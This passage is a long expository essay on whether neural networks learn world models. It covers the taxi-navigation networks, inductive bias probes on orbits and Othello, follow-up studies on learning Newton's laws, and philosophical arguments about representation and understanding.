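The clearest improvement is in the streets, as one would expect, because to predict the next state a network has to represent where a move leads. But the better map hardly improved the detour results.

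Both of these networks are much narrower than the original, in which the strongest intersection was the wrong one at 1.52% of moves. They make position errors less often, possibly because they trained for longer. Overlap between intersection directions doesn't explain the difference by itself, since the NextLat network made the fewest position errors even though its nearest directions were closer together (42°) than those of the other random-walk networks (47° and 48°).

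The method has so far shown little benefit for general language models. Teoh and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text. The best NextLat version averaged 59.2% on eight standard tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training.

### What remains of the original criticism

Vafa and colleagues wrote that their networks were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map, but this now looks wrong as a description of what the random-walk network represents. Their control ruled out only errors spread evenly over the rides, whereas Beckmann and colleagues found that the errors cluster in unfamiliar situations.

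The criticism holds up much better for the two networks trained on shortest routes:

| Measure | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Complete set of legal moves decoded | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
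| Rides completed despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

These two networks track direction well but current location less reliably, which may explain why detours so easily cause them to fail.

The decoding scores are much lower than those in the original study, in which linear probes read the current intersection with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.92 for the same networks. This is partly because the original figures are shares of examples, while 12.7% and 17.1% are shares of intersections that pass a 90% threshold. For example, a town might have two busy corners that each appear 400 times in 1,000 examples and eight quiet ones that each appear 25 times. If a probe is right 98% of the time at busy corners and 64% of the time at quiet ones, its accuracy is 91%, but only two of the ten corners pass the threshold.

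The results also depend on the decoding method. On the network trained on exact shortest routes, a trained linear probe was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. The network's activations therefore contain more information about position than could be inferred from the 12.7% figure. But teleportation succeeded in 20.5% of scenes with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the averages. Much of that information may be decodable even though the network doesn't use it in the way the test requires.

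The cause of an impossible turn doesn't matter to someone following the network's directions. Even if its internal map is accurate, the random-walk network still fails more than a third of rides when adversarial detours are frequent, so it isn't safe to use.

### Judging by outputs or by mechanism

The two groups also disagree about what a world model is. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by outputs alone, so a network that has a perfect map but sometimes loses track of its position hasn't recovered one. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the original study, accordingly reported that none of the navigation networks did well at forming a coherent world model.

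Definitions based on mechanism concern the network's internal state. The one from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires a simple mapping, which the decoded positions and streets seem to provide. Beckmann and colleagues use two conditions from philosophy. The representation must have the same structure as what it represents, and the system must exploit that structure. They argue that the streets satisfy the first condition and that the teleportation test shows the second is satisfied. The test shows that the network uses individual positions, but not that it plans over the street connections, so it is weaker support for the second condition than it may seem.

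Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026. The experimental results are mostly compatible, but the new ones undermine the inference that a network has an incoherent map because it produces incoherent routes. A definition based on outputs helps someone decide whether to rely on a network, while one based on mechanism is more useful for predicting where it will fail and working out how to fix it.

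Beckmann and colleagues prefer to study a network's "world modeling" rather than ask whether it has a world model. They use the term for several separate abilities: representing the streets, tracking the taxi's position, finding the legal moves and choosing one that leads towards the goal. Results from the networks support this division. Those trained on shortest routes can head for a goal without reliably representing the taxi's position. The large random-walk network responds to teleportation at more intersections than the smaller ones do, but it loses track of the taxi's position more often.

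## Whether models carry the underlying laws to new tasks

The taxi studies tested networks on producing routes, which they had learned to do in training. Knowing how something works should also help with new problems. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws give the same orbits but also apply to tides and cannonballs.

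In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this difference into a test they call an inductive bias probe. They give a trained network a small new task and examine how it answers cases that the new examples don't cover. Despite its name, the probe doesn't involve reading the network's activations.

### Learning from a few examples

A small dataset is always compatible with many rules. The rules that a learner tends to adopt anyway are its inductive bias. If a network has learned a world model, it should prefer rules that depend only on the state of that world. The test for games works as follows:

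1. The researchers choose a supposed state, such as the board, and write φ(x) for the state that a history x leads to.
2. They assign 0 or 1 to each state at random and label 100 histories accordingly.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset D, which means that they continue its training on the new task. The result is a prediction rule, m_D.
4. They record the rule's answers for new histories.
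5. They repeat this with 100 datasets and compare the answers for pairs of histories.

The two measures are

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB is how often the network gives the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and D-IB is how often it gives different answers for histories that lead to different states. Both resemble the compression and distinction tests, but they compare what the network learns from new data instead of its next-token predictions.

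One of the worlds in the study is a line of five positions. A walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left (L), moves it right (R) or leaves it in place. Take the histories R and RRL, which both end at position 2, RR, which ends at 3, and RRRR, which ends at 5. The table shows the scores for five invented ways of answering, if histories that a learner treats as unrelated get the same answer half the time:

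| How the learner answers | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| By which moves are legal next | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| By the last move | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always the same | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second learner can't distinguish position 2 from position 3, because the walker can move either way from both, but it can distinguish them from position 5, the end of the line. Even a perfect learner scores only 0.5 on D-IB here, because two positions often get the same label by chance. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect. The last two rows show why neither measure is enough by itself.

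For planets, the answers are numbers, so exact agreement is too strict. The researchers instead measured how close two answers are, on average over the datasets:

I(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

They compared this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state as input. A network that generalises by state should give similar answers to both members of a pair in the same cases as the oracle.

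### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

For the planetary study, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. The model predicted them very well, even for systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

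They then fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine an orbit. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

Another test asked for the force on each planet. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the real solar system's eight planets, using the true forces at 1% of the points. Its force predictions for the other points were poor, while the oracle's were good.

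They repeated the test with the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. From the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law in all five samples. From the network's predictions, it found a different formula each time, and none was close to Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. If m₁ is in units of the Sun's mass, it was never more than 0.001, so this formula gives practically the same force for every planet.

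Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The changing formulas are good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but weak evidence that it applied five other laws. All five samples were random selections from one fine-tuned network's predictions, and if those predictions follow no simple law, a search for short formulas can easily return a different one each time.

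The larger test was also harder for the network than for the oracle, which received the masses directly. A planet's acceleration is F/m₁ = G m₂/r², so its own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and even someone who knew Newton's laws couldn't work out the force from the orbit alone. To supply some of the missing information, the researchers added two true force values from every test system to the fine-tuning data, but the network still had to store a separate constant for each system.

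This objection doesn't explain the poor results for the real solar system, because the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. The correct formula was then (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the fitted formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ).

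### Three general language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning models from 2025. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in a prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting the Sun and gave an "outcome" for ten of them. Each outcome was the size of the gravitational force on the planet at that position, but the researchers didn't tell the models this.

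Within one system the masses are constant, so the outcome depends only on 1/r². In the published example, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.0000291. Multiplying it by the squared distance, 728, gives about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so the outcome there should be 0.0212/657, or about 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. The training data for all three surely included Newton's law, so this looks like a failure to recognise that the law applied, not ignorance of it. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

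### Sorting boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on two games, Othello and lines of two to five positions. The networks' top predictions were nearly always legal moves. On the lines, the probe scores were high with few positions and fell as the number grew, and the transformer scored lowest. All five networks scored lower on Othello than on the lines.

The researchers suspected that the networks treated different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second. Every other network also scored lower on the first kind, on both Othello and the line.

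They also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Its boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real boards. The taxi network similarly grouped intersections by their exits, which helps it avoid some illegal turns.

A network that sorted boards only by legal moves would score zero on pairs with the same legal moves, so a score of 0.46 shows a tendency rather than a strict rule. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways.

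The scores don't contradict the earlier evidence that Othello networks represent the board. The new tasks assign labels to whole boards at random, so two boards that differ by one disc may have opposite labels. A network that represents each square separately tends to give such boards the same answer, which lowers its D-IB even if it represents every square correctly.

### Probe scores and later performance

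A useful probe should predict how well networks learn realistic new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks to predict whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. They summarised the probe scores as the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance on the new tasks. They concluded that networks with better probe scores transfer better.

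However, they reported the correlations without their signs. Their published scores, some of which are in the table, lead to the opposite conclusion. "Untrained" networks started the new tasks with random weights.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Ratio | Accuracy, more discs | Accuracy, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 22.8 | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| RNN, trained on Othello | 0.63 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 79.2% | 96.4% |
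| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 4.5 | 75.4% | 96.7% |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 82.1% | 96.9% |
| Mamba-2, trained on Othello | 0.65 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 97.0% | 99.5% |

The untrained RNN, an older kind of network, has by far the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on the edge task. Its scores resemble those of the learner that answers at random, whose perfect D-IB makes the ratio very large. The correlation between the ratio and accuracy on the edge task is −0.96 across all ten networks, but it weakens to about −0.4 without the untrained RNN.

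Training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on the first task from 75% to 96% but didn't improve either probe score. The network must have learned something useful about the board that the probes don't detect. Low probe scores on Othello are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned nothing that transfers to other tasks.

### Changing how the network learns orbits

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues varied three things to test whether the design of the planetary experiment had kept the network from learning Newton's laws.

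The first was how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The tokens start as random vectors, so the network has to learn which intervals are next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on the trained network's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In smaller experiments on simple waves, the error followed

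1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate.

The problem disappears if the network receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then build up as it generates an orbit, and the planet may fall into the star or fly away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers made better predictions than networks that used tokens.

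These changes alone didn't lead to Newton's laws. The third change, to how many earlier positions the network could use, made the difference. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the star's pull. A network that receives only the latest two positions therefore has to compute little besides the force. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

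Liu and colleagues trained linear probes throughout the networks to read the force and the measurements of the ellipse, and kept the best score for each. The table shows approximate R² values:

| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so it favors fitting ellipses when a network is given a long history.

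These results are strong evidence against the claim that transformers can't learn force-like representations from orbits. The first experiment's design discouraged such representations, because it gave the network a long history and a task it could do well by fitting ellipses. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) adds to the evidence that the training set-up matters, finding that training a transformer to also output a planet's angular momentum improved its forecasts, even though the forecasts don't use the extra output.

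The reply doesn't show that the short-history network would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune it on a new task, or edit the force inside it to see whether the predicted orbit would bend. Part of the high force score may also be unsurprising. Rearranging the formula gives

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

which is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its correct output. A linear probe could compute this from any accurate network that keeps both positions. The size of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the probe's success in reading it is better evidence.

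Their solar systems were also simpler because all the stars had the same mass, so the planet's position was enough to determine the star's pull. In the original data, the stars' masses varied tenfold, and the network would need at least three positions to estimate the pull.

### Knowledge that fine-tuning doesn't use

A network may also fail a new task even though it represents the relevant quantity. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting the force out of the network. They measured how well the predictions correlated with the true force in 50 sets of unfamiliar systems:

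| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning also weakened the network's representations of speed and distance from the star. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had learned some physics and that the test destroyed it. They blame fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. This explanation seems to fit the test on the real solar system, which has only one star, but not the test on 10,000 simulated systems with different stars.

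Their probe shows only that the force is decodable. Its predictions were off by about 25% on average, so the probe didn't recover a precise version of Newton's law from the network. They also didn't make any edits to test whether the network uses the force to predict orbits.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show that a probe can decode a physical quantity that a network doesn't use. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy perfectly, but replacing this value with the energy from another state had no measurable effect on the prediction. The network didn't need the energy because the pendulum's angle and speed already determine its next state. They then trained a new output on the same activations to give the highest point of the swing. This output had to learn to use the energy, which determines how high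 the pendulum swings, and the same replacement changed its answers almost exactly as expected from the new energy.

Fine-tuning could do the same for a planetary network, but it isn't guaranteed to. With few examples, another way of fitting them may be easier to learn.

A successful transfer can also mislead. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained on simulations of exploding stars but predicted them badly. Linear probes on the unchanged networks could barely recover the total internal energy, with correlations of 0.2 or less. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, so the network had evidently learned the task during the test. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones, as Vafa and colleagues did for the games, helps to separate what a network learned in its original training from what it learned during the test.

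The planetary network's failure to predict forces also doesn't show that it had no model of orbits. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces predict the same path for a single planet around a heavy star, so accurate orbits can't show which of them a network uses. If the original network fitted ellipses, it had a good model of the shapes of orbits, and its failure would be no surprise, since Kepler couldn't have calculated the forces either.

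Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that turns a new dataset into predictions. By that definition, their result is direct evidence that the trained network doesn't carry Newton's laws to new tasks, because it didn't generalise as it would have if it applied them. The result is indirect evidence about what the network computes when it predicts an orbit. Editing the network's internal states would test that better.

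The definition based on learning is more useful to someone who wants to adapt a model to a new scientific problem. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a news article about the study, points out that people already use predictive models to estimate the properties of chemical compounds that nobody has made. A model's representation of force is of little help to them if only a specially trained probe can read it and ordinary fine-tuning erases it.

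## From internal models to understanding

Probes and edits can show what a network represents and uses. An argument that the network therefore understands also needs a premise about what understanding is.

### Andrew Ng's argument

Andrew Ng (2023), in *Does AI Understand the World?*, argues directly from Othello-GPT to understanding. Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team, and makes the argument in a short newsletter letter. In steps, it is:

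1. If language models only imitated the statistics of their training text, Othello-GPT would not represent the board.
2. Othello-GPT does represent the board.
3. So language models build models of the world.
4. A system that builds complex enough models of the world understands it to some extent.
5. So language models understand the world to some extent.

Ng acknowledges that there is no widely agreed scientific test for understanding, and therefore considers the question one of philosophy rather than science.

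Othello-GPT rules out the most extreme sceptical view, that a language model only looks up stored answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call such a system a Blockhead and suggest starting by assuming that a language model is one, then checking whether the evidence refutes this. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the evidence refutes it for Othello-GPT, because the model made legal moves even after an opening that had been left out of its training games.

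But a system that doesn't look up its answers doesn't necessarily have a world model in any demanding sense. It could instead rely on many narrow rules, like the one that Othello-GPT applies after a move on A4. Othello-GPT is also only one network. It refutes the claim that training on sequences never produces an internal model of what the sequences describe, but it doesn't show that language models in general build such models, or that a chatbot uses one to answer a particular question.

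The claim that a network uses only statistics also depends on what "statistics" means. The moves of a game determine the board, so a sceptic could call the board itself a statistic of the moves. No experiment could then refute the claim, but it would no longer count against understanding, because a person who works out the board from a written list of moves would also be using only statistics.

Ng also notes that language models that have learned to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages, and finds this hard to explain unless the models understand the world. The transfer suggests that a model represents the same request similarly in English and French. But a representation shared by several languages could still be about requests and texts rather than anything outside them.

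The letter gives no argument for the step from world models to understanding. Ng discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese handles Chinese text by following a rulebook. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. That reply answers an objection to machine understanding, but it isn't a reason to think any particular system understands.

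### From game networks to general language models

Ng has "little doubt" that models trained on human text also build world models. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who co-wrote the study that looked inside the taxi network, are more cautious in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment, because the game is a small closed world and the moves determine everything in it. Most of what people write about is open-ended and uncertain, and texts leave much of it out.

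They see further support in the seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard compared. Yuan and Søgaard trained all seven on Othello games, so the results show that the findings hold for other network designs but don't show whether they extend to ordinary text.

Two mechanisms that researchers first found in tiny networks provide better evidence. One is a copying mechanism called an induction circuit, first found in a two-layer network, which Llama-3.1-8B relies on to continue word walks. The other adds numbers by turning them into positions on a circle. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies that found related calculations in large language models, though there they work alongside rougher rules. So mechanisms from small networks can also appear in large ones, but not necessarily in as pure a form.

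The evidence that general models track state is mixed. They use internal markers to link people and objects to their attributes, but CodeLlama seems to search the text for a box's contents when asked, instead of keeping a record of every box. So we can't assume that a general model has something like Othello-GPT's internal board for each situation it reads about.

The same caution applies to failures. A network trained on taxi routes that fails after a detour is no more typical of general language models than Othello-GPT is. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suggests that large models might still be brittle because they rely on bags of heuristics on a much larger scale. That suggestion, like Ng's argument, depends on generalizing from small networks to large ones.

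### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a premise that could fill the gap in Ng's argument. Many philosophers think that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. If so, one can look inside a model for mechanisms that make such connections:

1. To understand something is to grasp the connections within it.
2. Language models contain mechanisms that make several kinds of connection, and they use them to produce their outputs.
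3. So language models have the corresponding kinds of understanding.

They distinguish three kinds, each of which builds on the one before:

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing or property | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Things and properties that go together as a matter of fact | Recall of facts; the board in Othello-GPT |
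| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A network that learned to add on a circle |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were only to this bridge, not to other bridges or landmarks. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

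The edit shows that later layers respond to the feature in a way that fits its content. However, it set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the range the network produces, and extreme edits can act through routes the network doesn't normally use. The variety of inputs that activate the feature is better evidence that the network connects different descriptions.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish fixed facts from changing ones in their account of understanding the state of the world. Marie Curie's profession doesn't change, so a model can store it in its weights. When her name appears in the text, neurons in the middle of the network add associated facts to the residual stream. Othello-GPT is their example for changing facts, because it has to work out the new board position after every move.

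### Adding on a circle

Their main example of principled understanding is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13.

The network soon memorised the sums in its training data but got most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump, known as grokking, happened only when training included a penalty on large weights, which favours one compact method over many memorised answers.

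Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add two numbers, it combines their angles, and it then checks how close each possible answer c comes to the result. Up to constant factors, its score for c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add. The sum runs over a few values of k, which sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The cosine is highest when c is the correct answer. The network needs more than one value of k because each one alone leaves close competitors. The table shows this for 55 + 71 with two values chosen for illustration (the network used five):

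| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The network could hardly distinguish 13 from 14 with k = 1, or 13 from 30 with k = 20. Only 13 scores highly with both values of k.

This is strong evidence that a network can replace memorised facts with a rule that generates them. It is less clearly evidence of understanding, since a clock also adds numbers on a circle and nobody thinks a clock understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network discovered its method by itself. But a second network given a copy of the finished weights would work in exactly the same way without having discovered anything. So either two internally identical networks can differ in understanding, or something other than discovery has to separate the network from the clock.

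Beckmann and Queloz can avoid much of this problem by relying on their weaker conclusion that models contain structures that work like parts of human understanding. The evidence supports that conclusion well. The claim that these structures are understanding also depends on the premise that making the right connections is enough for understanding.

They also note that the addition network can't change its method after training. They call this crystallised understanding, and distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new rule while solving a problem. They use ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different rule, to test fluid understanding, and report that language models typically do poorly on them. That is out of date for the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on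 them, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. A claim about mechanisms would also need evidence of how the model found the rules, which the scores alone don't provide.

### Many mechanisms at once

Even if a model contains a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding, it may not use that mechanism for a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that differ widely in quality and run at the same time.

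In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the answer is around 92, while another computes that the last digit is 5. Combining the two results gives 95. Neither part would be enough alone, and neither uses the addition method that children learn at school.

Mechanisms can also interfere with each other, so a model can have a mechanism for a logical rule and still give the wrong answer. Studies of logical reasoning found a circuit that correctly follows the form of an argument, whatever its content. But other mechanisms respond to the content, which makes models less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions".

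To separate these mechanisms more systematically, Merullo and colleagues (2025) distinguished weights that matter for many different inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs, the model got worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that recall and more general skills depend on partly different weights.

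If Beckmann and Queloz are right, the question "Does this model understand arithmetic?" may have no single answer. The same model could apply a general rule to one sum and combine rough estimates for another, and get both right. Beckmann and Queloz think this is a reason to trust models less than their scores would suggest, because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

### When an internal state is a representation

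All of these arguments assume that the states inside a network are about something, which a sceptic can question. A climate simulation calculates temperature, pressure and wind at many points, and a program could find the jet streams in its numbers, although no variable in the simulation stands for a jet stream. The board might be present in Othello-GPT in the same way, recoverable from its internal states although none of them stands for it.

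Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that, in philosophy, a representation is a part of a system whose function is to carry information about something outside the system, and so to help the system behave appropriately. They distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state, from the content, which is what the state represents. In Othello-GPT, the vehicle might be a direction in the activations, and the content might be that D4 holds one of the opponent's discs.

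In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language models. Applied to the Othello board, they give the following results:

- **Information.** The state has to carry information about what it represents. Linear probes read almost every square correctly, and did so much better than a summary of the moves without the flips would allow.
- **Use.** The network has to use this information. When researchers changed the colour of a disc in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit.
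- **Misrepresentation.** The state has to be able to get things wrong. After a move on A4, early layers sometimes mark a disc as "yours" when it is "mine", and later layers correct this.

The third criterion needs a standard for what counts as wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a state can represent something if it carries information about it and has a suitable history of selection. Training can provide that history. If training kept a direction because it carried information about D4, then the direction's function is to track D4, and it is wrong when it doesn't match the real square. Such errors can affect behaviour. The taxi network often made impossible turns when the signal for a wrong intersection was strongest.

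The network's representation of the Othello board therefore meets all three criteria. The jet-stream objection fails because the network uses this representation to choose its moves, whereas a climate simulation has no separate step that reads off the jet streams and acts on them.

### Whether the network uses the structure

Other theories hold that a system represents the world partly because relations between its internal states match relations between things outside it, so individual states that carry information are not enough. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in certain places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to some models of navigation, rats may use these relations between cells to plan a short route.

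Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why a match alone isn't enough. Matches are very easy to find. By coincidence, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent asteroids. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams requires that the system exploits the match, which involves two conditions:

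- Later processing has to respond to the relations between the internal states. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and these differences might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
- The match has to help explain why the system succeeds at its task. The asteroids fail this condition, because they make no difference to whether the frog catches flies.

By this standard, the evidence for the Othello board is incomplete. Editing a disc shows that the network responds to the state of a single square, but not that it responds to relations between its vectors, such as the similarity between the vectors for neighbouring squares. Beckmann and Queloz found that these vectors form a rough grid when plotted in two dimensions, but they didn't test whether the network uses the grid. They also warn that some of the grid may come from the probes, because Li and colleagues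 had found a fainter one with probes trained on random mixtures of the moves.

Williams gives the example of a 2024 experiment on relations by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who studied how language models complete a pattern such as France, Paris, Poland, Warsaw. At certain layers, the models added a vector that turned a country into its capital. When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it could turn China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu, but in 37% of cases it had no effect. Where it worked, the later layers apparently responded to the difference between a country's vector and its capital's, whatever the country.

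### Whether text can be about the world

The Othello result doesn't settle whether a model trained only on text can represent things outside text. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. The octopus has never seen a coconut and can't connect the word to one, so they argue it doesn't know what "coconut" means.

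Williams thinks that this kind of objection doesn't rule out representations of the real world. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. An internal structure represents part of the world if the system exploits the match between them.
2. A match with the world could help a system to produce the right text, even if it only ever receives text.
3. So a system that only handles text could represent the world.

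But word statistics often match the world too. If a model's vectors for colours are arranged like the colours themselves, this might be only because people use the words for similar colours in similar ways. The model would then be relying on the vectors' match with language, and their match with the colours would be a side effect.

Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what counts as success. Williams illustrates this by imagining that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, but not if its task is to tell the truth.

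Williams proposes that a model's training determines its task. Next-word prediction rewards the likely word even when it makes a statement false. Many chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. If people reject answers because they are false, this training favors true answers, and giving them becomes part of the model's task.

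In the example, though, people who hadn't heard about Kraków would still prefer "Warsaw", so their feedback selects for what they believe. Those beliefs usually match the truth better than raw text does, but the two kinds of training differ only in degree.

Williams also suggests adjusting a model's activations so that the relations between countries and cities match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, and seeing which adjustment helps the model more. The two can differ because, in text, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. For a model trained only on next-word prediction, "helps" would mean improving its predictions of likely words, even if they make a sentence false. Chen and colleagues took a step toward this experiment by editing city coordinates, but they judged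 such a model by whether its answers were true and didn't compare geography with word statistics.

Experiments on Othello come close to making this comparison. Edits to the network's internal representation of the board succeeded even for positions that no legal game can reach. This suggests that the network relies on the representation matching the board, and not just on it matching patterns in lists of moves.

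Even so, the Othello result offers little evidence about whether a language model can connect words to physical things such as coconuts. A computer program generated the games, so they consisted only of moves and the rules that connect them, with no physical discs. The network can represent the state of the game without referring to anything physical.

Philosophers disagree about whether and how language models represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that large language models meet important conditions from all the main theories of representation. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, asks what such a model represents as a whole, in the way that a scientific model represents its subject. Ruyant argues that it represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers construct, not the world directly.

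Showing that a language model has internal states with content wouldn't establish that it understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that a system can have such states without understanding language or having a mind.

### A computer made of dominoes

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, attack the step from world models to understanding directly. By a world model they mean a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which these states change. Their argument is:

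1. A system could track all of this correctly and still miss the reason why something happens.
2. Human-level understanding includes grasping such reasons.
3. So having a world model is not enough for human-level understanding.

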